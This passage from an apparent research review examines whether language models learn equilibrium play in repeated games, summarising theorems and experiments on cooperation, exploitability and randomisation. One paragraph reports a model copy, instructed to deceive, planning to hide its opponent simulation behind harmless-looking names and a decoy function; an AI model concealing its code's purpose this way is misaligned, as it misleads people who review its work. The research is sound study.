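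In an earlier version of the paper, Nachbar (1996) gives an example in matching pennies. Each player thinks the opponent either always plays heads, always plays tails, or flips a fair coin. A best response is to choose a side in round 1 based on the player's initial beliefs, then play as if the opponent will keep repeating its first move. This does no harm if the opponent is really flipping a coin.

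Suppose both players open with heads. After that, the player who wins when the coins match always plays heads, and the player who wins when they differ always plays tails. The matching player loses every round from round 2 onwards. It has seen one head followed only by tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so it becomes certain that it faces a fair coin and has no reason to change.

Extending the list of strategies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the players consider every strategy that depends on at most the last ten rounds. To best respond, a player has to exploit whatever they learn about the opponent's strategy, and this takes a more complicated strategy than any on the list. A player could instead consider every possible strategy, but then no set of beliefs leads to good forecasts against all of them. In matching pennies, an opponent can defeat any forecasting method by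 playing tails whenever the method gives heads a probability above one half, and heads otherwise. Every forecast then gives the actual move a probability of at most one half. Nachbar proved the general conflict for both matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, however much the players care about future rounds.

This left open whether some specially chosen beliefs might work. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, ruled that out for certain games. In their example, two people play matching pennies for treats such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake. Each knows how much they enjoy each treat, but not how much the other does.

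If one player's forecast makes heads the better choice, that player will choose heads. An opponent who forecasts well will foresee this and choose whichever side wins against heads, which makes the first player's forecast wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. But a strictly rational player randomises only when both sides are worth exactly the same to them, which requires a forecast that fits their tastes exactly. At any point in the game, only finitely many histories are possible, so there are only finitely many possible forecasts. The players' tastes can take any value within a range, so the chance of an exact fit is zero.

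The general theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the players use all their moves in every equilibrium. Each player's values for the outcomes must also be shifted by small random amounts that only that player knows. If these shifts are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to forecast the other, and play never settles near equilibrium. This holds for every method of learning from observed moves, whether or not the players plan ahead.

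Rock-paper-scissors is such a game, and a model's slight preference for the word "rock" could act as a private payoff. But the proof assumes that players randomise only when they are exactly indifferent between moves. A language model at a temperature above zero randomises even when it isn't indifferent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The result does give a reason to expect trouble between two very capable models that always choose the move they calculate to be better, even by a tiny margin.

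An observer who looks only at averages can miss this failure. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent's past move frequencies will continue and best-responds to them. Foster and Young note that in matching pennies, these frequencies approach the equilibrium mix. According to Nachbar, each player comes to believe that the other is flipping a fair coin, although typically neither randomises and their moves form patterns over time. In some larger games, the moves cycle in a way that is obvious to an outside analyst, but the players never detect it.

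### Which games allow learning

These results are compatible. Kalai and Lehrer showed what follows if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and Nachbar showed that broad beliefs generally don't contain one. Foster and Young described games in which no beliefs lead both players to forecast well.

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) narrows the conflict between learning and best response. Nachbar's argument requires players to be able to learn any play that their list of strategies allows, including play that makes no sense for the opponent. In a game where both sides want to coordinate, for example, an opponent could miscoordinate forever, but it would hurt itself by doing so. Norman points out that players need to forecast only the play that results when both are trying to do well. With this weaker requirement, learning and best response become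 compatible in many coordination games.

They remain incompatible in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, at least for players who don't put much weight on the future. The test is whether some fixed move, when the opponent best-responds to it, earns as much as the player could guarantee with any strategy. Rock-paper-scissors fails because every fixed move earns −1 against a best response, while choosing uniformly at random guarantees an average of 0. An opponent that exploits a predictable player is serving its own interests, so the player can't dismiss it as irrational. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1 passes because defection earns 2 even against a best-responding opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more.

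In one of Norman's examples, the players use mirrored strategies, much as two copies would. Each wants to make the same move as the other, so they randomise until they match by chance, and then they match in every later round. This makes learning easy, because the players have reached an equilibrium and need only predict that the matching will continue.

Norman also describes work by Noguchi showing that learning can approach equilibrium if players respond smoothly to their beliefs instead of always taking the exact best response. The result requires carefully chosen initial beliefs and concerns games with slightly perturbed payoffs. It suggests that some randomness in a model's choices could help two learners approach equilibrium, even though it slightly lowers each one's expected payoff in any given round.

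### Do reasoning models get there on their own?

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It argues that reasoning models can approach Nash equilibrium in repeated play without further training if they infer the opponent's strategy from the history of play and eventually best-respond to it.

Because language models don't reliably pick the best move given their beliefs, Kang uses a looser rule. The model draws one guess about the opponent's strategy, with each strategy's chance of being drawn equal to the probability the model gives it, and then plays a best response to that guess. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the model loses at most the probability that two such draws would disagree, compared with playing the best move given its beliefs. A model that is 90 percent sure of one strategy and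 gives another the remaining 10 percent loses at most 0.18. At 99 percent, it loses at most about 0.02.

The main theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth and both players eventually come close to best-responding. From some round onwards, their play is close to what a near-equilibrium of the remaining game would produce, but the theorem gives no estimate of which round. It also excludes games that fail Norman's test, and Kang gives rock-paper-scissors as an example.

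Kang argues that a player can learn about an opponent who is also learning, because an adapting opponent still follows one fixed rule for turning histories into moves, and the player needs to learn only that rule. This is correct, but the player must already have considered that rule as a possibility. For models that act on a single guess, Kang assumes a finite menu of possible strategies that includes the opponent's true one. When both players use this procedure, the opponent's true strategy is to guess from a menu and then best-respond. A menu of simple templates such as tit-for-tat won't contain that strategy, which is the difficulty Nachbar identified.

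The assumptions also conflict with each other. Every strategy on the menu must give each move at least some minimum probability after every history. The true strategy is on the menu, so the real opponent must keep playing every move occasionally. But an opponent that has become sure of its beliefs and best-responds to them will stop playing inferior moves. Both can be true only if the opponent is exactly indifferent between all its moves, a coincidence that Foster and Young's proof also depends on. Letting the players make occasional random mistakes would remove the conflict, but their play would then contain an error that never disappears. The main theorem doesn't need the minimum probability, so the conflict affects only Kang's argument that models acting on single guesses satisfy the theorem's conditions.

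In Kang's experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played five games for 200 rounds. One was a prisoner's dilemma and another was a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes. The others modelled sales promotions by rival firms, a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a seller who may pass off poor goods. Kang compared asking the model directly for a move, asking it to forecast the opponent's next move before choosing, and using the full procedure of guessing the opponent's strategy and simulating how various replies would fare over the next 20 rounds. There were 20 matches for each combination of game and method.

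The first three result columns give the share of rounds 161 to 180 in which both players' moves fitted any equilibrium Kang listed for the game. For the last three, the prompt included a description of one cooperative equilibrium and an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it, and only moves on that equilibrium's path counted.

| Game | Any: direct | Any: forecast | Any: simulate | Specified: direct | Specified: forecast | Specified: simulate |
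|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 92.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60% | 100% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Promotions | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Helper | 64.5% | 100% | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Seller | 0% | 100% | 89.8% | 0% | 0% | 93.5% |

The high scores for "any equilibrium" are weaker evidence of learning than they appear, most clearly in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as equilibria there. Two mirrored deterministic copies can produce only those outcomes, so they would score 100 percent even if they ignored the history.

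Mirroring cannot explain all of the results. In the promotions game's specified equilibrium, the firms take turns, with one running a promotion while the other charges its regular price. Copies that always made the same move could not alternate this way, so something in the prompts or the sampling must have made the two players act differently. The simulations did help the models keep to a plan that depended on future rewards and punishments. But the prompt had already told each player what to expect of the other, so the experimenter supplied the shared expectations that are hard to explain in theory.

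With the forecasting prompt, the models cooperated in every scored round of the prisoner's dilemma when told to expect cooperation. Kang's explanation, that this was a best response to optimistic beliefs, doesn't fit the payoffs of a single round. A player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so a player who forecast cooperation and considered only the next round would defect. The models must have been doing something else, perhaps following the description in the prompt or taking later rounds into account.

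In a further experiment, Kang withheld the payoffs and showed each player only noisy versions of its own. The noise was large enough to reverse the smallest payoff differences in about a quarter of comparisons. The models that ran simulations still followed the specified equilibrium in 71 to 98 percent of the scored rounds, while those using the other two methods almost never did.

All of these matches pitted one model against itself, so they don't show whether two different models would settle down in the same way. The scores measure only whether the players' moves fitted an equilibrium, not whether either player's forecasts were right. Even the theorem requires accurate forecasts only for histories that arise, so two players can meet its requirement while staying permanently wrong about how the other would respond to a move that neither ever makes.

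## Why steady cooperation hides the opponent's strategy

When both players in a prisoner's dilemma have cooperated for a dozen rounds, the next move is easy to predict, but the history doesn't show what either player would do if the other defected. A player needs to know this to choose a best response. Conversely, an opponent that plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random has a very simple strategy, but nobody can predict its next move.

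### Four strategies, one history

Four well-known strategies cooperate for as long as the other player does:

- Always-cooperate cooperates in every round.
- Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move.
- Grim trigger, the strategy of the "grim" player described earlier, defects forever once the other player has defected.
- Win-stay/lose-shift repeats its last move if that move scored 4 or 6 and switches if it scored 1 or 2. It therefore cooperates when both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects when their moves differed.

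Under Bayes' rule, a move shifts the odds between two strategies only if one was more likely than the other to make it. As long as nobody has defected, all four strategies cooperate with probability 1, so the odds don't change. If tit-for-tat seemed three times as likely as grim trigger before round 1, it is still three times as likely after a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation.

Steady cooperation is evidence against other kinds of player. Suppose an observer gives a 20 percent chance to each of the four strategies and to a fifth player that flips a coin. Each cooperative move halves the coin-flipper's odds, so after ten rounds they have fallen by a factor of 1,024. The other four strategies are now at almost 25 percent each and are as hard to tell apart as before. No round provides any evidence about which of the four the opponent is using, so more rounds of cooperation don't help, whereas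 a long enough match of rock-paper-scissors will expose a slight bias.

Accidental defections would help, because a player's reaction to one is evidence of its strategy. If each player made the wrong move 1 percent of the time, about 28 percent of 16-round matches would contain at least one accidental defection. Language models that cooperate without fail never slip, so a player who wants to know more has to defect on purpose.

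### What one defection reveals and costs

Suppose a player defects once after a run of mutual cooperation, with k rounds still to come. The last column compares the player's total with the total from steady cooperation. It assumes that the player restores cooperation with the smallest possible loss of payoff, or keeps defecting if cooperation can't be restored.

| Opponent | Its next move | The move after that, if the player has returned to cooperation | The move after that, if the player has defected again | Effect on the player's total |
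|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | gain of 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | defect | cooperate | defect | loss of 1 |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | defect | defect | cooperate | none |
| Grim trigger | defect | defect | defect | loss of 2k − 2 |

Defecting once to test the opponent always earns 6 instead of 4 in that round. Against tit-for-tat, the player then accepts one round of punishment, scoring 1 instead of 4. Against win-stay/lose-shift, a second defection earns 2 instead of 4 and brings the opponent back to cooperation. Against grim trigger, the player's best response is to defect in every remaining round, earning 2 instead of 4 each time. With ten rounds left after the test, that is a net loss of 18 points, including the 2 points gained in the test.

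The opponent's first reply to a defection only separates always-cooperate from the other three strategies. Telling those three apart takes at least one more round, during which the player must also choose a move. Returning to cooperation at once is right against tit-for-tat, but it raises the loss against grim trigger to 2k − 1. Against win-stay/lose-shift, the player loses 3 points in total, because it must still defect a second time to restart cooperation.

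Defecting to test an opponent can raise a player's total score only if it reveals an opponent the player can exploit. With ten rounds left, a player who defects once, cooperates once and then defects to the end gains 20 points against always-cooperate and loses 19 against grim trigger. The decision to test depends mostly on which of these two opponents is more likely, and a history of steady cooperation can't distinguish them. A player who thinks grim trigger is clearly more likely should not test, even if that player is excellent at inferring opponents' strategies.

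Defecting later to test the opponent risks fewer points but is less useful. In the final round, defection gains 2 points against any of the four, but the match ends before the opponent can respond.

Models sometimes cite a long record of cooperation as a reason to continue cooperating. *The Memory Curse* (2026) quotes Llama 4 Scout in the traveler's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to undercut the other. When the model could see only two past rounds, it weighed that temptation against the risk of punishment in the next round. When it could see 80, it cited the long record of cooperation, mentioned tit-for-tat and recommended continuing to cooperate. The reasons a model states may not be what drives its choice. Also, 80 rounds of cooperation are no better evidence of tit-for-tat than two.

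Other models do defect. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against five scripted opponents. In one match against always-cooperate, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. Defecting raised its score, but nothing in the first seven rounds distinguished this opponent from grim trigger, which retaliates permanently after a single defection. The prompts would have been the same against either opponent, so the model would have been just as likely to defect against grim trigger.

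### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

In a self-confirming equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993), each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the other player, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. They may still be wrong about what the other player would do in situations that never arise, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct about that too.

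Two unconditional cooperators can be in a self-confirming equilibrium. Suppose each believes that the other is playing grim trigger, and the match is likely enough to continue after each round that cooperating is the best response to grim trigger. Both cooperate throughout, and each sees only the moves it expected. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could earn 2 extra points per round by always defecting. The false beliefs benefit both players, since cooperation would be at risk if either learned the other's actual strategy.

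Mistaken beliefs can also trap players in a bad outcome. Suppose two players defect in round 1 and then copy each other's last move. Each believes that the other always defects, so both keep defecting and earn 2 per round. If one of them tried cooperating for two rounds, it would lose 1 point in the first and gain 2 in the second, and the pair could then continue to cooperate. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call false beliefs about off-path play "superstitions" in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, and warn that players may never escape a bad equilibrium if they don't experiment enough.

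Something similar happened in Das and Dube's matches against tit-for-tat, where the model saw only the latest ten rounds. Once these filled with mutual defection, the model increasingly judged that its opponent always defects, and it kept defecting. Das and Dube note that the model isn't always wrong to give the true opponent a low probability, because several opponents can produce the same ten rounds. Tit-for-tat, a provoked grim player and an unconditional defector all look alike after ten rounds of mutual defection, just as the four cooperative strategies do after ten rounds of mutual cooperation.

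Levine and Fudenberg compare the problem to a gambler choosing between slot machines. A few bad results can lead the gambler to abandon the better machine for good and never learn that it is better. The comparison slightly understates the risk of experimenting in the prisoner's dilemma, because a bad pull on a slot machine costs one coin, while a defection against grim trigger affects every later round.

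Players could also use the opponent's payoffs to judge how it might respond in situations that play never reaches, as in the version of self-confirming equilibrium developed by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999). This helps rule out responses that would make no sense for the opponent. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both retaliation and forgiveness can make sense, depending on what the opponent expects to happen next, so knowing its payoffs isn't enough to predict which it would choose.

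### Asking models about rounds that never happened

An experimenter can test a model's strategy without sacrificing points in a match by inventing the history of play. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for mainly describing how individual matches turned out instead of finding the strategies behind them. They described the game to each model without naming it, called the moves L and R, and asked for a move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. They asked each of these five questions 50 times. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator 0.

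The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the other had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay/lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
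| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between Forgiver and win-stay/lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects for one round after the other player has exploited it, then offers to cooperate again. Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with some chance of cooperating after the other player defects.

After mutual cooperation, all five models cooperated every time. After being exploited, they all defected in the next round, except Llama, which sometimes cooperated. The large differences appeared one round later. If an opponent defected once and then cooperated, Claude would return to cooperation after one round of punishment, while GPT-4o never would.

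None of this was visible when the models played each other. Pal and colleagues ran one ten-round match for each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model against a copy of itself. When the prompt said that the match would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When the prompt said that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its matches, and the others still cooperated throughout.

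GPT-5's last move does give some evidence about its strategy. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses last-round behaviour to separate models that cooperate for strategic reasons from those that keep cooperating even when nobody can punish a defection. This helps an experimenter, but an opponent sees the last move only once the match is over. The last move also doesn't show how a model would react to a defection in round 5.

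Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five inferred strategies would score against each other if each round had a 1 percent chance of being the last. Gemini's strategy has an 18 percent chance of opening with a defection, which happens to test how the other strategies respond to one. This barely lowers Gemini's average score against the strategies of Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, which soon resume cooperation, but it lowers the average from 3 points per round to 2.59 against GPT-4o's grim strategy.

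Some of these strategies also have a weakness that steady cooperators never discover. A player who always defects against Claude's strategy earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as from cooperating. If the match might end after any round, defecting is slightly better because the 5 comes before the 1. With a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, the advantage is about 0.01 points per round, which is enough to keep Claude's strategy from being a Nash equilibrium. The strategies of GPT-4o and Llama are still Nash equilibria.

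These answers may not show what the models would do in a real match. A model that cooperates in all 50 answers could still have a true cooperation rate as low as about 93 percent, so the method can miss rare defections. More seriously, the prompts showed only one past round, while the ten-round matches showed every past round. When the prompt showed only a round of mutual cooperation, Claude cooperated every time. In a further experiment that also showed the round before, Claude defected every time if the other player had exploited it in that earlier round. Testing longer histories quickly becomes impractical, because there are 262,144 possible histories of nine rounds.

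A model's strategy also depends on its prompt. Telling Llama that the interaction would end with a 1 percent probability after each round changed its strategy from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger. Its behaviour during mutual cooperation stayed the same, so an opponent that hadn't seen the prompt would have had no sign of the change. Claude defected in every situation when told to maximise its own points and cooperated in every situation when told to "be a saint". A player therefore can't look up its opponent's strategy in a table like the one above, even if it knows which model it faces.

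### Letting players read each other's programs

Another way to expose off-path behaviour is to have each player submit a program and let the other read it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which no player can gain by replacing its program while the others keep theirs. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, such an equilibrium can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is equivalent to its own and defects otherwise. A player who switches to a program that defects then loses the other's cooperation.

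In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can use access to an opponent's code. They first gave models the code of 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. After the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right for 88 percent of the programs. Its accuracy fell only to 84 percent when they also replaced all the other names with meaningless strings, so the model was mostly following the programs' logic. Models did worse on programs that involve chance.

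The question in this code-reading test covers only what happens while the other player cooperates. The correct answer is "yes" for always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay/lose-shift, so a model could score perfectly without knowing how any of them responds to a defection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, the model saw the results so far and the opponent's program from the previous stage. While running, the new program could also read the opponent's current code. The researchers gave the model one of three instructions: maximise its score, do so cooperatively, or use deception where that would help.

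The programs used the opponent's code much more in the first stage than in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, settling on variants of tit-for-tat that respond to the history of moves. But the model still responded to its opponent when writing them. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found only 9.9 percent of later strategies unrelated to the opponent's previous program. One likely reason the programs used less of the opponent's code is that the model had no earlier program to study in the first stage, so its own program had to do any code-reading during play. From the second stage on, the model could study the opponent's last program before writing its own.

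In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, one copy made full use of this access. It worked out that its opponent followed a fixed rule, then wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the most profitable move. The copy had been instructed to deceive, and it planned to hide the simulation behind harmless-looking names and a decoy function, but it left the decoy out of the finished program. Across all the runs, players instructed to deceive didn't score much better than their opponents.

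A player who can see the opponent's program doesn't need to provoke the opponent to learn how it would react. The player can run the program on an invented history that contains a defection and see the reply without losing any points. This makes it easy to tell grim trigger from tit-for-tat before the first round.

The player still has to understand the code and work out a best response to it. In these experiments it also has to guess what the opponent will submit next, because the language model writing the programs is as hard to read as before and can replace its program at every stage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that assuming perfect transparency may overstate what players can know in practice. A language model that chooses each move directly has no short program to show its opponent. If a program picks rock, paper or scissors at random, its code shows that there is no pattern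 but doesn't help the player predict the next move.

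## How close language models come to equilibrium play

Two language models may score near zero in rock-paper-scissors because both play close to equilibrium. The scores alone can't confirm this, because two copies making identical moves, or two players repeating the six-round cycle, would have the same totals. A better test is to put a model in the same situation many times, or to calculate how much a well-informed opponent could win from it.

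### Matching pennies with a larger prize

Foster ran such a test with a lopsided version of matching pennies, which the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had given to human subjects in 2001. Row wants the two choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. In multiples of a base prize, the payoffs are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
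| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability t, Column earns 2 − t from Left and 1 + t from Right, which are equal only when t is one half. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns 1 + (k − 1)q from Top and 2 − q from Bottom, which are equal when q is 1/k. Raising k makes Top more attractive to Row, but Row still plays Top half the time in equilibrium, and only Column's mix changes. Column should play Left 50 percent of the time when k is 2, 25 percent when k is 4 and 12.5 percent when k is 8.

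Three of the six models have published weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster had the models make each decision in a new conversation, against a participant they would never meet again. For each role and value of k, the open models answered 1,440 times and the commercial ones 360 times. The prompt had twelve versions, which varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which they appeared.

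When they reasoned before answering, all six models played Top as Row more often than in equilibrium. At k = 8 they chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, close to the 96 percent among Goeree and Holt's subjects. A Column player who expected this could always play Right and earn almost 2 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.5.

### Averages that only look like mixing

At k = 2, the same models almost always picked whichever action came first in the prompt. Gemma did so all 1,440 times, Nemotron 1,438 times, Qwen 1,432 times, and each commercial model at least 348 times out of 360. Because Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, Top made up between 48.9 and 50.3 percent of each model's replies, and the models seemed to play Row perfectly. An opponent who knew the listing order could have predicted nearly every move.

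The models showed similar quirks when they answered without reasoning. At k = 4 and a base prize of $100, Gemma always played Top when the prompt listed it first and never when the prompt listed it second. Nemotron was more sensitive to letters, choosing an action 48 percentage points more often when it was named Z than when it was named W.

Some of the variation was real, in that Haiku as Column at k = 8 gave different answers to the same prompt. It played Left in 17 percent of replies, not far from the equilibrium rate of 12.5 percent. Foster read 20 of Haiku's replies as Column, along with 28 from Gemma and Qwen. All 48 tried to work out the equilibrium mix, and all but three of Haiku's got it right. They then argued for a single action instead of randomising. In one reply, Gemma said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.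 Some of Haiku's replies chose Right because the equilibrium plays it more often, while others chose Left because it gave the two players more in total. Haiku's mix came from this difference in arguments, not from an attempt to be unpredictable.

Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. Foster varied it for the open models when they answered without reasoning, and higher temperatures moved the share of each choice towards one half, whatever the equilibrium was. When Gemma played as Column at k = 8, its share of Left rose from 28 to 32 percent, further from the equilibrium share of 12.5 percent.

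### Seeing past choices

In a repeated game, a model's input also includes its own earlier moves, which could help it detect that its play is predictable. Foster tested this in a separate task with no opponent and no payoffs. The prompt instructed the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise, for ten decisions in a row, with its earlier choices listed.

Without that list, reasoning models almost always chose the more likely letter, even when the stated odds were only two to one. With the list and equal odds, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters from one decision to the next 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen's. Fair coin flips would produce that split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

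When a letter's stated probability was one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent draws would again give exactly three in about 12 of the 48. The two models were keeping to a fixed count, which makes the last choices in a sequence easy to predict. The other models still chose the likelier letter nearly every time.

These habits may not carry over to a real game, where a model's task involves more than hitting a target. If they did, an opponent in matching pennies could bet on a switch every round and win at least 80 percent of the time against five of the six models, even though the move counts would look ideal throughout.

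### Adding a random-number tool

Foster also offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it almost every time, and their choices matched the target about as closely as chance allows. In the game, several models failed to use it. Gemma drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2, where the payoffs favored neither action, but in only 7 percent at k = 4 and k = 8. Haiku drew one in nearly every decision.

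Foster estimated exploitability by splitting each prompt's replies into two halves, finding the opponent's best fixed action against one half, and measuring that action's payoff against the other. Using the same replies to choose and score the action would have counted chance patterns as gains, as happened in Lanctot and colleagues' test of a uniform player. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prompts. All figures are for models that reasoned before replying.

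| Model | Top at k = 8, without tool | Top at k = 8, with tool | Opponent's gain, without tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 99% | 24% | 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 56% | 14% |
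| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With the tool available, an opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. Foster couldn't distinguish the gains against Haiku and Luna from zero, but that is weak evidence that they were unexploitable, because the commercial models gave only ten replies per prompt and the simulated opponent had just five to learn from. Foster's upper bounds on the gain for an opponent who knew the exact probabilities are 14 percent against Haiku and 18 percent against Luna.

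Nemotron's 56 percent without the tool comes largely from its tendency to choose the first action listed when playing as Column. When Left was listed first at k = 8, Row could play Top and get 8 instead of an equilibrium payoff of 1.875.

These models' play therefore has plenty of regularities, at least in a one-shot game, but they are harder to use in a repeated match. Foster's simulated opponent had seen the model answer the same prompt 5 or 20 times. In a match, the history grows every round, so the opponent never sees the model answer the same prompt twice and has to guess which parts of the history matter. Foster leaves open whether an adaptive opponent would learn to exploit these biases.

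### Card games against an exact equilibrium

Stronger models seem to play much closer to equilibrium in card games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games, so models can't have memorised the solutions. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight. Players bet, can risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and simultaneously choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff" if either of them has a pair.

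Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 such games. Each match was a single deal, and each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time. The models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know who their opponent was. Strength ranged from 0.72 chips per game above the average model for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 2.56 below it for Llama 3.3 70B.

Shadarevian and colleagues then solved 27 of the games and had ten of the models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95 percent interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

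Breaking even shows that a model makes few outright mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model is unpredictable. A program that always plays rock also breaks even against an equilibrium opponent. The researchers therefore looked at individual decisions. In 99.1 percent of the tournament decisions they could score, GPT-6 Astra chose a move that gives up nothing if both players follow the equilibrium from then on. Next, they took decisions where the equilibrium mixes and gave each model the identical prompt ten times. Astra changed its answer at only 9 percent of these decision points, and the strongest models nearly always gave the move that the equilibrium plays most often. (The requests to some of Google's models used a fixed random seed, so their repetition says little.)

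Opponents seem able to gain very little from this repetition. If a model followed the equilibrium everywhere else, an opponent who best responded to its habits at these decision points would gain about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest.

### Why repetition can be cheap

Foster's game shows how a completely predictable player can be hard to profit from. As Column at k = 8, Gemini 3.8 Flash played Right in all 360 replies when it had no tool. Row's best response is Bottom, which earns 2 every time, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 1.875. Row gains less than 7 percent from perfect prediction because Column already plays Right seven times out of eight in equilibrium. Gemini's payoff would fall by much more, from 1.5 to 1, because the game is not zero-sum at this k, unlike the card games. By contrast, a player who always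 plays rock, which is played only a third of the time in equilibrium, loses a full point per round to the best response.

In a card game, a given decision may also come up rarely, so a habit that loses 1 chip at a decision reached once in 50 deals loses an average of 0.02 chips per deal. Many decisions also have several equally good moves. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different moves in a solved game, both moves were optimal 83 percent of the time.

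Hidden cards also make a player harder to predict. A player who always bluffs with some weak hands and never with others follows a fixed rule, but the shuffle randomises the hand and the opponent can't see it, so the opponent can't tell when a bluff is coming. Rock-paper-scissors has no hidden cards, so a model that always answers the same prompt in the same way can vary its moves only through the history, which its opponent can also see. Good results in card games are therefore weak evidence that a model would be unpredictable in rock-paper-scissors.

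### What the small gains leave out

The estimate of 0.06 chips covers only decisions where the equilibrium mixes between actions, and assumes that the model plays perfectly everywhere else. A real opponent could also exploit the model's other mistakes. The weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal to an equilibrium player that made no attempt to exploit them. A best response to their whole strategy must win at least that much on average, so their full exploitability is at least about seven times the estimated 0.13.

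An opponent can also gain more from two habits together than from the two separately. Suppose a reply loses the opponent 1 chip per deal against equilibrium play, and each of two habits improves that result by 0.8 chips. Against a player with only one of the habits, the reply still loses 0.2 chips per deal, so the opponent gains nothing by using it. Against a player with both, it wins 0.6 chips per deal.

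The frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, so those matches don't give a useful lower limit on their full exploitability, which may be close to 0.06 chips or well above it. The 23 unsolved games include most of the hardest ones, where even the frontier models are more likely to make mistakes.

Even so, an opponent would struggle to notice a gain as small as 0.06 chips in its score. Together, the five frontier models played about 540 matches against the equilibrium strategy, and the uncertainty was still about a quarter of a chip either way. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of deals, an opponent would need roughly 10,000 deals to detect a gain of 0.06 chips. This supports the premise that the best models play near equilibrium in this kind of game, at least as measured by scores.

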